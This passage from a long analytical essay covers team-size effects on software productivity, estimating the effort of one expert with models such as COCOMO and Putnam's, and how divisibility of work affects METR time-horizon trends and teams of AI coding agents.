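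Ingo Scholtes, Pavlin Mavrodiev and Frank Schweitzer reached the opposite result in 2016 with 58 popular projects, each with more than 50 developers. They defined the team as everyone who had committed in the past 295 days, because a developer inactive for longer had less than a 10% chance of returning. They measured output over seven days, both in commits and in characters changed. Per active developer, commits fell as team size to the power −0.24 and characters changed as team size to the power −0.36. With twice as large a team, each active developer therefore made 15% fewer commits and changed 22% fewer characters. Team size accounted for only 16% of the variation in commits per developer and 8% of the variation in characters changed. Maillart and Sornette compared the two methods in a 2016 reply, *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*.

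The reply's title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer who found that each member of a group achieves less as the group grows. Scholtes and colleagues attributed the decline in software teams to coordination. They traced who edited whose code and found that output per person fell fastest in the projects where these links between developers multiplied fastest. *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) examines the same idea with more detailed records of who owned each piece of code.

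Sornette and colleagues offered two explanations for their result. One is that developers prompt each other to do more, as when a change exposes a bug that somebody else fixes. The other is that a few people write most of the code in open-source projects, and a larger group is more likely to contain one of them. When contributions are unequal enough, this makes total output grow faster than the number of people, even without cooperation. A manager who adds an ordinary programmer to a team would get no such benefit. Another problem is that Sornette and colleagues counted developers by their commits. A busy week before a release brings out more people and more work from each of them, which would appear in the formula as a gain from team size.

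Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, describe a study by Murić and colleagues that allows for unequal shares. It defines an effective team size

*n* = 2^*H*, with *H* = −Σ *f*ᵢ log₂ *f*ᵢ

where *f*ᵢ is the share of the work that person *i* does. Four people with equal shares have an effective size of four. If one of them does 85% of the work and the others do 5% each, it drops to about 1.8. Among projects with fewer than 20 contributors, productivity was higher where effective size was lower, that is, where a few people did most of the work with occasional help. Brooks had recommended something similar, a "surgical team" in which a few specialists make most of the changes and the others support them.

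### Why the studies disagree

Maillart and Sornette attributed the conflicting results to the choice of projects. Most of their projects were small, and only 30 of the 164 had more than 50 developers, while Scholtes and colleagues had deliberately left small projects out. Both results could then be right, each for its own range of team sizes.

Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Big Data = Big Insights?* with a purpose-built sample. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the 2016 study. After filtering projects on GitHub, the site that hosts most of them, they counted 95,763 with two to four people and only 28 with more than 871, so a random sample would have contained almost only small teams. They therefore sorted the projects into ten bands by size, drew 28 from each and discarded the unsuitable ones, which left 201 projects with more than 100,000 developers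 in total.

They measured output in eight ways, including commits, lines changed and code complexity, over periods of 42 weeks. Output per head fell with team size on all eight, so differing definitions of productivity do not explain the disagreement, at least among measures taken from the code. Without adjustment, their coefficients imply that output per head is 13% to 21% lower in a team twice the size. The drop was 22% to 30% when they held constant how many colleagues' code each person edited and how much of that editing was on other people's code.

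Gote and colleagues think that ignoring these patterns of collaboration can reverse the result. Developers who edit the code of many colleagues tend to produce more, and among small teams the number of such colleagues rises with team size. A sample made up mostly of small teams can then show output per head rising with size, even though it falls among teams with equally dense collaboration. The weakness of this adjustment is that people who edit more will also edit more colleagues' code, so the number of colleagues is partly a measure of output. The unadjusted 13% to 21% is therefore the safer guide to what happens when a team is larger.

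Gut and Goldman ran the method of each original study on the other's projects and found that the choice of projects mattered less than the method. The method of Sornette and colleagues showed output growing faster than the team in 55 of the 58 large projects that Scholtes and colleagues had studied. The method of Scholtes and colleagues showed output growing more slowly than the team in 130 of the 159 projects that Gut and Goldman could trace from the sample of Sornette and colleagues.

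Gut and Goldman found a fault in each study. They could reproduce the 2014 figures only by discarding every period in which the slope was not statistically significant, which removes slopes close to zero. Without that filter, the number of projects in which output lagged behind team size rose from 4 to 30, out of 206. The 2016 method counted each project from its first day on GitHub, when a founder often uploads code written earlier. One person then appears to have done a great deal of work, which makes every later, larger team look slow by comparison. Leaving out the first 330 days raised the number of projects whose output grew faster than the team from 29 to 76.

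After both corrections the methods still disagree. On roughly the same 200 projects, output grows faster than the team in about 85% of them by one method and about 37% by the other. The definition of a team, which Gut and Goldman left for later work, is a likely source of the remaining gap. A five-day count includes only people who worked that week, while a 295-day count includes anyone who made even one small change in that period, and popular projects attract many such people. Gote and colleagues used a similarly long period, and the alternative they tried was two years.

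| Study | Projects | Who counts as the team | Result of doubling the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sornette and colleagues | 164, mostly small | People who committed in the same five days | About 26% more output per head |
| Scholtes and colleagues | 58, all with more than 50 developers | Anyone who committed in the past 295 days | 15% to 22% less per active developer |
| Gote and colleagues | 201, spread evenly over sizes | Anyone who committed in the same 42 weeks | 13% to 21% less per head |

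None of the three studies has data on how many hours people worked. Maillart and Sornette say that the time people actually spend on the project would be the proper measure of input, but that researchers do not have this data. Output per contributor is thus a poor substitute for output per person-month. If a project doubles its number of contributors by attracting people who each give it one evening, its output per contributor will fall even if every hour is as productive as before.

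The tools that extract the records are another source of error. Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Oops!... I did it again*, repeated three influential studies of software projects with four extraction tools each. The conclusions of two studies held with every tool, but in the third, the figures differed enough between tools to change the conclusion.

The effects of project size and team size are also hard to separate, because big programs usually have big teams. Brooks reports an experiment in which a single programmer, with no colleagues to slow the work down, needed about 178 hours for a program of 3,200 words and less than a quarter of that for one half as long. The studies of commercial software that Gut and Goldman review have less clear results than the open-source ones. Lavazza and colleagues discarded more than half of an industry database for poor quality, and in most of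 what remained they could not tell with statistical confidence whether larger projects were more or less productive. Two literature surveys, covering 121 and 99 publications, report that larger teams are somewhat less productive per person.

On balance, output per head probably falls with team size, by roughly a seventh to a fifth for each doubling, but the drop varies so much between projects that the average helps little in predicting any one of them. That loss is far too small to make a larger team slower, since doubling the team would still raise total output by about 60% to 75%.

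### Teams of AI agents

Researchers have begun to ask the same questions about teams of AI agents. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reviews evidence that adding agents tends to help on tasks that divide into parallel parts, but can make results worse on tasks whose steps depend closely on one another, because of communication overhead and coordination errors. These findings are close to Brooks's first two premises. Training should matter less for agents, since a new copy has the same general knowledge as the first, though it still has to read the project.

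Agents may also duplicate each other, and if ten agents make the same mistake, asking all ten is no better than asking one. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a formula for how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence, with two parameters fitted to a small trial run. If the second parameter is above zero, each added agent brings some new evidence, but if it is near zero, the team reaches a size beyond which more agents add nothing. The formula is about how much the agents' answers differ and whether they make the same mistakes, so it applies better to a panel voting on an answer than to a team dividing up a building job.

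*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports experiments with growing numbers of collaborating agents. It proposes a fixed structure, based on Brooks's surgical team, that limits how many agents take part and how much they interact. The findings suggest that this structure helps a group of agents grow by keeping coordination overhead down.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to people who direct AI agents. In its model, more powerful agents raise each person's output, but they also add to the work of every colleague who must combine that output with their own. The model predicts smaller teams, and the paper suggests that five engineers with frontier agents could match fifty without them. This prediction is theoretical and not based on measurements of real teams. It also assumes that people must combine the work themselves, though agents might take over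 much of that task.

### What a person-month still measures

Brooks never objected to the person-month as a measure of cost. The unit goes wrong when someone reads it as a measure of progress.

The four specialists, for example, spent 32 person-months over eight months on their project, before the review. If eight people had done the job instead, and output per head had fallen by the 13% to 21% that the figures of Gote and colleagues imply, the work would have taken about five months and between 37 and 41 person-months. The staffing decision would have increased the person-months by 15% to 27% and cut the duration by more than a third, although the problem was no harder.

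Differences between kinds of work are far larger. Brooks quotes figures from Joel Aron of IBM for nine large systems, sorted by how much the programmers and the parts of the system had to interact. A person-year produced 10,000 instructions where there was very little interaction and 1,500 where there was a lot. More complex systems require more interaction, so we cannot use these figures to separate the difficulty of the work from the effort of coordinating it. Brooks says the same about similar data from Bell Laboratories.

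The amount of work in a person-month also varies. Charles Portman, a software manager at the British computer company ICL, found that his teams' jobs were taking twice as long as estimated and asked them to keep daily logs. The logs showed that the teams spent only half of the working week on programming and debugging, which explained the whole estimating error. At that rate, a person-month of 167 hours contains about 84 hours of work on the project, somewhat less than GAO's rule of thumb allows.

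A team's person-month total includes training, meetings, repeated effort and time spent on other things, as well as the work the problem required. A capable expert working alone would avoid some of this extra time but would have to learn whatever the rest of the team already knew.

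## Converting a team project into one expert's time

The single-expert equivalent of a project is the number of focused work-hours one capable expert would need to do the team's work alone. Team size is not enough to calculate it, because the expert would save time on coordination and lose time on unfamiliar work, and the number of people on the team does not show how much of either. For the four specialists, dividing their 32 person-months by four gives eight months, which is only how long each of them was busy. Using the full 32 months assumes that the expert does every part as fast as the specialist in that field and still spends as much time in meetings as the whole team did.

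No one seems to have measured how long one expert would take to do a large team project. The closest research is in software cost estimation, which has long studied how a project's labour relates to its calendar time.

### COCOMO

Barry Boehm, in *Software Engineering Economics*, describes the best-known estimating formula, the Constructive Cost Model or COCOMO, published in 1981 and based on 63 finished projects. Sullivan and Darabond (1986), in *A decision support system for planning, control and auditing of DOD software*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, give the equations of the simplest version, Basic COCOMO:

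*E* = *a* × *S*^*b*

*T* = 2.5 × *E*^*c*

*S* is the program's size in thousands of lines of code, excluding comments, *E* is the effort in person-months and *T* is the schedule in months. The constants depend on the kind of project. "Organic" projects are fairly small, with a stable setting, little need for invention and no great hurry. "Embedded" projects need much invention, must fit inside a larger system and have tight deadlines. "Semidetached" projects fall in between. The last two columns apply the schedule equation to the four specialists' 32 person-months.

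| Kind of project | *a* | *b* | *c* | Schedule for 32 person-months | Average team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic | 2.4 | 1.05 | 0.38 | 9.3 months | 3.4 people |
| Semidetached | 3.0 | 1.12 | 0.35 | 8.4 months | 3.8 people |
| Embedded | 3.6 | 1.20 | 0.32 | 7.6 months | 4.2 people |

If the specialists' project were an organic software job, COCOMO would give a schedule of about 9.3 months with three or four people, and its effort equation would imply a program of about 11,800 lines. The specialists' eight months of work and ten months of calendar time are both close to that schedule, but the calendar time is close only by luck, because the formula has no term for waiting on an outside reviewer. A COCOMO person-month is 152 hours and the specialists' is 167, so converting their labour gives 35 COCOMO person-months and a schedule of 9.7 months.

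The average team size is *E* divided by *T*, which for organic projects equals *E*^0.62 ÷ 2.5. This equals one person when *E* is 4.4 person-months, and the recommended schedule for any larger project requires more than one person on average.

The *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000), from the University of Southern California's Center for Software Engineering, gives figures for faster and slower schedules in the model's successor. Compressing a project into 75% of its normal schedule raises the effort by 43%. Stretching it to 160% leaves the effort unchanged, because the effort saved by using a smaller team roughly offsets the effort added by running the project for longer. For the specialists, 160% of 9.3 months is about 15 months, with a team of two. One person taking 32 months would be at more than 340% of the normal schedule, but the manual's table ends at 160% and COCOMO II has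 no data beyond that.

### Putnam's model

Lawrence Putnam's model, sold under the name SLIM, has a much stronger link between labour and time:

*S* = *C* × *K*^(1/3) × *t*^(4/3)

*S* is now the number of lines delivered, *K* is the labour over the software's whole life in person-years, *t* is the development time in years and *C* is a constant for how productive the organisation is. Solving for *K* gives

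*K* = *S*³ ÷ (*C*³ × *t*⁴)

For a program of a given size, labour is therefore inversely proportional to the fourth power of the schedule. Boehm gives the example of a project that can halve its cost by taking 19% longer, about twelve months instead of ten, and calls this trade-off the most controversial part of the model.

The specialists' project, which took four people eight months, shows why. If development takes a constant share of the lifetime labour, a schedule of *t* months needs 32 × (8 ÷ *t*)⁴ person-months. One person working full time supplies *t* person-months in *t* months, which is enough when *t*⁵ = 32 × 8⁴, or *t* = 10.6. By this arithmetic, one person would take less than three months longer than the team and use a third of the labour.

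That is an extrapolation far beyond any schedule Putnam had in mind. Lecture notes from Harvey Mudd College, *Putnam, Norden, Rayleigh Curves*, say that each project has an optimal staffing level and that work becomes less efficient above it and well below it. The fourth power has weak support even at ordinary staffing levels. According to Shape of Code's *Putnam's software equation debunked* (2024), Putnam derived the equation partly from a line fitted to nine projects. D. Ross Jeffery looked for the same pattern in 47 commercial projects in 1987, and the plot is a random scatter. Jeffery's own regression found that output per person-month varies with total labour to the power −0.47 and hardly depends on the schedule (an exponent of −0.05). For a program of fixed size, this implies that labour rises very slightly with time, and that one person would need about 37 months for the specialists'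 project.

In *impossible region revisited*, Putnam's company QSM reports that projects finished this century typically take, in months, 2.0 times the cube root of their effort in person-months. The multiplier was 2.15 in Putnam's 1978 data and 2.5 in Boehm's. With the 2.0 multiplier, a project of 32 person-months would typically take 6.3 months with a team of five. The similar multipliers show that companies staff projects much as they did in the 1970s, but not what would happen if a company staffed a project differently, which a single-expert equivalent depends on.

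### How accurate the estimates are

These models have a mixed record even in their ordinary use, predicting what a team will need. Basic COCOMO came within a factor of two of the true effort on only 60% of Boehm's own 63 projects, and within 20% on a quarter of them. Intermediate COCOMO, which adds 15 ratings for things like programmer ability and required reliability, came within 20% on 68%. Boehm and Valerdi (2008) report in *Achievements and Challenges in Cocomo-Based Software Resource Estimation* that COCOMO II came within 30% of the true effort on 75% of its projects, and within 30% of the true schedule on 64%. The model's constants came from these same 161 projects, so its predictions for other projects should be less accurate.

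Kemerer (1986), in *An Empirical Validation of Software Cost Estimation Models*, ran four models, including COCOMO and SLIM, on 15 finished projects from one consulting firm. The models' average errors, measured as the gap between estimated and actual effort divided by actual effort, ranged from 85% to 772%. A model that overestimated the specialists' project by 772% would put it at about 280 person-months. Adjusting the models to the firm's own records helped a great deal, and the best of them then explained 88% of the variation in effort.

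Newer versions do better without such adjustment, though still not well. *Accuracy of Contemporary Parametric Software Estimation Models* (Toka and Turetken, 2013) tested four models on 51 projects from an international database. The average error in effort was 74% for COCOMO II and between 34% and 41% for three commercial models, one of them SLIM. For duration, all four had errors of 81% to 99%. These averages exclude five projects with errors above 500%. But the database lacked most of the inputs COCOMO II needs, so Toka and Turetken set those to average values, which probably made its estimates somewhat less accurate.

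Academic replacements have not clearly performed better either. *Negative Results for Software Effort Estimation* (2016) found that none of the newer methods it tested ranked better than COCOMO II or a simple variant of it.

All of these tests also make the models look more accurate than they would be in planning, because the researchers knew how large each finished program was, whereas a planner has to guess. Boehm judged that cost estimates made when a program is only an idea can be off by a factor of four in either direction, narrowing to 1.5 once the requirements are written down. The "actual" effort recorded for a project is also unreliable, because organisations disagree about whether to count training, secretaries, technical writers and unpaid overtime. Boehm thought these differences could change a reported total by more than 20%, and often by a factor of two.

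Only this last problem matters for a finished project like the specialists', since nobody has to forecast anything. But these tests compared estimates with what teams actually used. None had one person repeat a team's project, so a model could pass them all and still be badly wrong about how long a lone expert would take.

### The specialists' project in three steps

Without such an experiment, the best available method is to start from the team's total and correct it for what would change.

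The naive figure is 32 months, one person doing all the work at the team's pace.

The second step removes the time spent on coordination, which Brooks blamed for late projects. If coordination took 20% of the specialists' time, 80% of the 32 months remains, or 25.6 months.

The third step adds time for the specialties the expert knows less well. Suppose each of the four specialties accounts for 6.4 months of work, and the expert works at full speed in two of them and half speed in the other two. The two familiar specialties still take 12.8 months, but the other two take 25.6 instead of 12.8, for a total of 38.4 months.

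In general, if *P* is the team's person-months, *c* the share spent on coordination, *u* the share of the remaining work that is unfamiliar to the expert and *s* the number of times longer the expert takes on it, then

expert's months = *P* × (1 − *c*) × (1 + *u* × (*s* − 1))

Only the 32 comes from the example's records. The other three inputs are assumptions, and the answer moves a good deal with them:

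| Coordination removed | Time on unfamiliar half, against a specialist | Expert's months |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 times | 32.0 |
| 20% | 1.74 times | 35.1 |
| 20% | 2 times | 38.4 |
| 20% | 3 times | 51.2 |
| 10% | 3 times | 57.6 |
| 30% | 1.5 times | 28.0 |

In the first row the two corrections cancel out, so the naive figure can be right by accident.

The 1.74 and the 3 come from COCOMO II, which has separate multipliers for a team's experience with the type of application, the computer platform, and the language and tools. A team with two months or less of experience in all three needs 1.74 times the effort of a team with a year in each, and three times the effort of a team with six years. Half speed therefore looks reasonable for a programmer moving to an unfamiliar kind of programming, but it may be far too generous for a programmer who has to do the chemistry. In the other direction,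 the expert would get faster over the year or so spent on each unfamiliar specialty.

COCOMO's size exponents offer a rough check on the 20%. Since *b* is above 1, a program takes more effort than its four quarters would as separate projects, and the USC Center for Software Engineering attributes this extra effort mainly to communication between people and to fitting the parts together. Splitting a project into four saves 7% of the effort with the organic exponent, 15% with the semidetached one and 24% with the embedded one. A lone expert would avoid the communication but would still have to fit the parts together, so 20% is probably somewhat high for a simple project.

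Better data on some of these inputs would not be hard to collect. If the specialists logged their hours by activity for a few weeks, the logs would replace the 20% figure, and their timesheets would show how the work divided among the specialties. To replace the half-speed figure, someone could pay each specialist to do sample tasks from the other three fields and time them the way METR times its baseliners. The tasks would need to last days or weeks, because very short ones exaggerate how much being new to a field slows people down.

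Checking the final figure is harder, because it would take one person 38.4 months and cost about $920,000 at the hourly rate Kwa and colleagues used. Giving the same 200-hour project to several teams and several lone experts would be much cheaper, but they might not build the same thing. Boehm describes two experiments in which teams wrote programs to the same specification, and the longest program was three to five times the length of the shortest.

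The result is in months at work, but the single-expert equivalent is in focused hours. At 167 hours a month, 38.4 months is about 6,400 hours. Applying GAO's rule that 60 to 80 percent of the working day is productive to that number would subtract meetings and e-mail twice, since the 20% already excludes them. Adding half for the unfamiliar work to the team's 3,200 to 4,300 focused hours instead gives roughly 4,800 to 6,400 focused hours.

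### Projects with no single-expert equivalent

The formula always returns a number as long as *s* is finite. For some projects it isn't.

Some projects need skills that no one person has. If a project needs a heart surgeon and a specialist in designing computer chips, no value of *s* works for the part the expert can't do, because a chip designer couldn't finish the surgery even with unlimited extra time. Counting the time the expert would need to train first gives something like fifteen years, but most of that is the length of a medical education, so the next project that needs a surgeon would get nearly the same figure. Before anyone adds up hours, the rule for "capable expert" has to specify whether learning a second profession counts.

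Other work must happen in two places at once. Two astronomers who time the same eclipse from different continents do a few hours of work each, but one astronomer couldn't do both parts, however long they worked. One person can do work at distant sites if the parts don't have to overlap in time. COCOMO II adds 22% to the effort of a project spread over several countries with only telephone and post to connect them, but one person could do that project by working through each site's share in turn.

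Work can also go out of date faster than one person can do it. Belady and Lehman proposed a law, cited by Boehm, that a program in use must keep changing or become steadily less useful. A later analysis of their data supported this law but not most of their others. COCOMO II allows for changing requirements by adding discarded code to the program's size, so a project that delivers 100,000 lines and throws away 20,000 counts as 120,000. The planner picks one percentage of discarded code for the whole project, but for a lone expert that percentage should grow with the schedule, because the requirements have more time to change.

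Suppose that a fixed share *d* of all finished work goes stale each month and must be redone. A team of *n* people with *W* person-months of work to do then finishes after

*t* = −ln(1 − *d* × *W* ÷ *n*) ÷ *d*

months. The formula has an answer only if *d* × *W* is less than *n*. With 32 person-months for the four specialists and 38.4 for the single expert, the schedules are:

| Work going stale each month | Four specialists | One expert |
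|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 38 months |
| 1% | 8.3 months | 48 months |
| 2% | 8.7 months | 73 months |
| 3% | 9.1 months | Never finishes |

If 3% of the finished work needs redoing each month, the specialists lose about a month, while the expert gets 87% of the way and then spends every working day redoing old work. The expert never finishes if the rate is above 2.6% a month, which isn't extreme for, say, a survey of a fast-moving field or a product that depends on other companies' software.

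The single-expert equivalent of a very large project can be calculated, but nobody could ever check it because it exceeds a human life. For a program of a million lines with the worst ratings on its scale factors, COCOMO II's formula gives about 14,000 person-months, or almost 1,200 years for one person.

### Using the figure to rank projects

A natural reply is that the single-expert equivalent is hypothetical and doesn't need to be achievable. On this view, we can still use an estimate of 1,200 years to tell that a project is bigger than one that would take a person six months, just as we can use horsepower to compare engines without involving any horses.

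The reply works for projects of very different sizes. Suppose coordination takes 10% to 30% of the team's time, and half the work is unfamiliar to the expert, who takes one to three times as long on it. The conversion then multiplies the team's person-months by between 0.7 and 1.8, so two projects are certain to keep their order if one has more than about 2.6 times the person-months of the other.

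When projects are closer than that, conversion can change their order completely. The four specialists' project took 32 person-months, while another project took four people from a single field 36 person-months and a third took one person 30 months. By raw labour, the single-field project is the largest and the solo project the smallest. With the same 20% for coordination, the single-field project becomes the smallest at 28.8 months, the solo project stays at 30 and the specialists' project rises to 38.4. The ranking of projects like these therefore depends as much on assumptions about coordination and unfamiliar work as on the projects themselves.

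The reply fails completely for projects that one expert could never finish alone. Ranking them as infinitely long puts an afternoon two astronomers spend observing an eclipse above the million-line program. Leaving them out is better, but then the ranking omits projects that need several people for reasons unrelated to their size.

Ranking projects also requires a less precise figure than applying a cut-off does. Deciding whether the specialists' project is longer than 5,000 focused hours means choosing a value between 4,800 and 6,400, and that choice depends on how many of the hours at work were productive, which nobody in the example recorded.

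## Long projects that split into short tasks

Two projects that each take one expert 5,000 focused hours can be very different kinds of work. One may be a single problem in which every step builds on the last, while the other is 5,000 unrelated one-hour jobs. An AI system that does one-hour jobs reliably could finish the second project but might make no progress on the first.

### What counts as one task

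METR handles this by restricting what it calls a task to coherent, self-contained work that nobody can trivially split into independent parts. By this rule, solving a thousand one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task. METR treats a search through ten million words the same way, because many people could each search part of the text. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

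Cotra gives her METR colleague Tom Cunningham's example of counting how many times *Anna Karenina* mentions a horse. One reader might need ten hours. If 300 people share the pages, each needs about two minutes, and then somebody has to add up 300 numbers. It is hard to say how long this task really is. The maths problems come in natural units of an hour, but a reader's share could be a page, a paragraph or a line, and the task gets shorter as the shares get smaller.

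The word "trivially" also leaves intermediate cases unclear. Engineers can divide a month of programming among several people, but only after someone has worked out how the pieces fit together. That split isn't trivial, so the work still seems to count as one month-long task under METR's rule.

### Total work and the longest dependent chain

Two quantities determine how much a team can shorten a project. Total work, *W*, is the number of hours that all the steps take when added together. The longest dependent chain, *D*, is the number of hours in the longest run of steps that people must do one after another. A team of *p* people can do at most *p* hours of work in an hour, so it needs at least *W*/*p* hours. It also needs at least *D* hours, because the steps in the chain cannot overlap. The time *T* therefore satisfies

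*T* ≥ max(*W*/*p*, *D*)

The finishing time also has an upper limit if anyone can do any step, free people immediately start any step that is ready, and communication takes no time. Whenever someone is idle, every ready step is already under way, so the longest remaining chain is getting shorter. The team therefore spends at most *D* hours with someone idle. It spends at most *W*/*p* hours with everyone busy, so it finishes within *W*/*p* + *D* hours, which is at most twice the lower limit.

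Suppose two projects each take 5,340 hours of work, the same as the four specialists' project. In one, people classify the contents of a large archive, and the longest chain of dependent tasks (agreeing on categories, sorting one box and merging the results) takes 40 hours. In the other, engineers repair an old system fault by fault, and the longest chain takes 1,300 hours.

| Team size | Archive, least possible hours | Repair, least possible hours |
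|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,340 | 5,340 |
| 4 | 1,335 | 1,335 |
| 10 | 534 | 1,300 |
| 50 | 107 | 1,300 |
| 200 | 40 | 1,300 |

One person would need the same time for either project, and so would a team of four, but a larger team would finish the archive sooner. Dividing *W* by *D* gives the largest useful team, which is about four people for the repair and about 134 for the archive. The specialists' records are consistent with either project. They finished in eight months, so their longest chain took at most eight months, but it could have taken only a week.

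The same limits apply to AI agents. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* reports how long agent teams of different sizes took on tasks that the researchers had divided up in advance. It compares the results with Amdahl's law, which gives the maximum speed-up from adding processors when part of a job cannot be shared. Teams gained almost nothing on tasks whose steps mostly depended on one another. Even on highly parallel tasks, the speed-up was well below the maximum.

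Part of the shortfall comes from a trade-off that *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) describes for teams of coding agents. Giving dependent steps to the same agent reduces communication but leaves that agent with a longer chain of work. Dividing the work more finely shortens the chains, but more steps then depend on other agents' work, so the agents must communicate more. The shortest time a team can reach in practice is therefore longer than the theoretical *D*.

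### Does work become more divisible as it gets longer?

Cotra argues that longer projects split more easily into short tasks. People can't usefully split up a job of about an hour, such as debugging one failing test, because each action depends on what the last one revealed. An eight-hour job such as writing a simple browser game splits a little better, but the game logic and the graphics keep affecting each other, so one person working through the day is probably fastest. A month-long project benefits from a design document and a list of separate jobs that several people can do at once. Teams nearly always break up projects of several person-years.

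In Cotra's view, hardly any task is a year long in the way that fixing a simple bug is an hour long. A possible exception is a mathematician who struggles with one conjecture for a year before a breakthrough. Most software projects that take many person-months seem to her more like collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. If an extreme version of this is true, agents that consistently complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Some agents would divide the work and others would do the pieces, and with good records, no single agent would need to understand the whole project.

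By the same reasoning, Cunningham suggests that the calendar time a large team needs may be a better guide to a task's intrinsic difficulty than the time one person needs alone. In the terms above, this replaces *W* with something close to *D*, since a big enough team's time is mostly the longest chain plus whatever it loses to communication. The archive would then count as a 40-hour project and the repair as a 1,300-hour one, which matches the intuition that the repair is harder.

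METR pays individuals to do its tasks, and timing a large team, as the proposal requires, would cost far more. Someone would also have to decide how large the team should be, since the best size for the archive is more than thirty times the best size for the repair. METR's existing data cannot show whether team time works better because, according to Cotra, the two measures are very similar for tasks of up to about 20 hours.

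### What this would do to the trend

If Cunningham is right, time horizons measured in solo hours should start rising much faster once agents can handle tasks that take a few weeks. The table illustrates this with invented figures for the fastest team's time. It assumes that the length of the projects agents can complete, measured in team time, doubles every four months.

| Time for one person | Time for the fastest team | Months for agents to advance from the row above | Doubling time in solo hours |
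|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 20 hours | | 4 months |
| 167 hours | 60 hours | 6.3 | 2.1 months |
| 2,000 hours | 200 hours | 6.9 | 1.9 months |
| 20,000 hours | 400 hours | 4.0 | 1.2 months |

Someone who looked only at solo hours would see progress more than triple in speed, even though the agents improved at a constant rate. A forecaster who extended the four-month trend from 20 hours would expect agents to reach one-work-year projects after 27 months, but in the table they reach them after 13. If no project had a chain longer than some fixed limit, the solo-hours horizon would become infinite as soon as agents passed that limit.

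The conjecture also implies that the curve Nguyen and Fithian fitted, which is nearly flat between two and thirty minutes, should flatten again somewhere beyond 30 hours, the end of the range their data cover well. ErnestScribbler's finding that the doubling time is robust does not rule this out, because solo hours would overstate difficulty more and more as tasks get longer.

Cotra's own forecasts show how hard it already is to extend the trend. In January 2026 she expected the best model at the end of the year to have a horizon of about 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40. Starting from about five hours, a seven-month doubling time gives 16 hours after a year, the faster trend since 2024 gives 43, and the trend within 2025 alone gives 54. By March, after Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, she raised her guess to more than 100. She also said that Cunningham's conjecture, if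 true, would make it very hard to set an upper limit.

The November update to METR's chart falls between her two guesses. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase each year, the same rate given in the forum post *METR Time Horizons* early in 2026. The post predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) used a sizeable share of computing budgets. So far, neither the slowdown nor the sharp rise has appeared.

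A sharp rise would be hard to recognise early. In September 2025, METR's David Rein told Filan in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that fitting bends to 10 or 15 data points is "pretty sketchy". His best guess, held with low confidence, was that time horizons would double steadily every four months.

METR's chart is also a poor place to look for the effect. METR chooses tasks that do not split easily, so a team has little advantage over one person on them, however long they are. Solo-hours horizons should jump only if METR's longest tasks can be split. Kwa notes in his January post for METR that its tasks are all self-contained, whereas most human projects lasting months require collaboration. If Cotra is right that long indivisible tasks are rare, METR will have to either stop lengthening its tasks or accept some that are partly bundles of shorter tasks. If it accepts them, a sudden acceleration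 on the chart could reflect a change in the tasks as much as a change in the models.

### Objections

Cotra doubts the extreme version of her own argument. Dividing a six-month project so precisely that people with no view of the whole could carry it out might take two months. The longest chain would then be at least about 330 hours, against roughly 1,000 for the whole project. An agent limited to 80-hour tasks could do most of the pieces but not the division. If that limit doubled every four months, it would reach 330 hours in about eight months and 1,000 in nearly 15. Being able to split the project would therefore bring the date forward by about six months, which matters but falls far short of letting the agent complete projects of any size.

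She also thinks people on a project benefit from an intuitive grasp of its purpose that written job tickets do not fully capture. But she argues that agents are cheaper and more patient than people, so they could write far more documentation than a human team ever does. More documentation helps, however, only if someone knows what to write down. In METR's debugging example, the engineer does not know the next step until the previous repair has failed, so no one could have written a ticket for it in advance.

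Some problems may be impossible to divide among people. Andrew Wiles worked on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years. Seven mathematicians would probably not have finished it in one year, since much of the work was finding an approach that might succeed. Once the proof existed, other people could check its parts separately. So whether people can divide a problem may depend on how much is already known about it.

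Cotra's argument also requires agents that *consistently* complete 80-hour tasks, but METR's headline figure is for 50% success. Suppose a 2,000-hour project consists of 25 pieces of 80 hours, and an agent has an even chance on each. The chance of completing all 25 on the first attempt would be about one in 33 million. If a test shows which pieces failed, agents can repeat those, and about 50 attempts should be enough. But this assumes that every failure is due to chance, whereas METR's GPT-5 agent failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon. If the same were true here, about eight of the 25 pieces would never get done.

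### What teams of agents have built

Several companies tried this on large software projects in 2026. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, had organised hundreds of agents into planners, workers and judges to build a web browser. The agents ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code, according to a post that the developer Simon Willison quotes. Cursor later conceded that the browser was far from polished. In February, Anthropic's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) described 16 agents that worked without active human supervision to write a compiler that can compile the Linux kernel.

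Cursor's next experiment is more informative because it compared two ways of organising the same models. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes how the company had agents build SQLite, a widely used database, in the programming language Rust from its 835-page manual. Planner agents divided the work and worker agents carried it out. After four hours, the new system passed 73% to 85% of a test suite that the agents did not know existed, depending on the models used, while the older system passed 11% to 77%. Every version of the new system later reached 100%.

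The older system failed mostly at coordination. With xAI's Grok 4.5 in every role, its agents saved 68,000 changes in two hours, about 70 times the new system's pace, and ran into more than 70,000 conflicts between agents' edits. The new system had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours. In the old run, 1,173 agents edited a single file, and planners unaware of one another produced three separate packages for the same query language. With Anthropic's Fable 5 as planner, both systems passed every test, but the old one's database engine had 64,305 lines of code and the new one's had 9,908.

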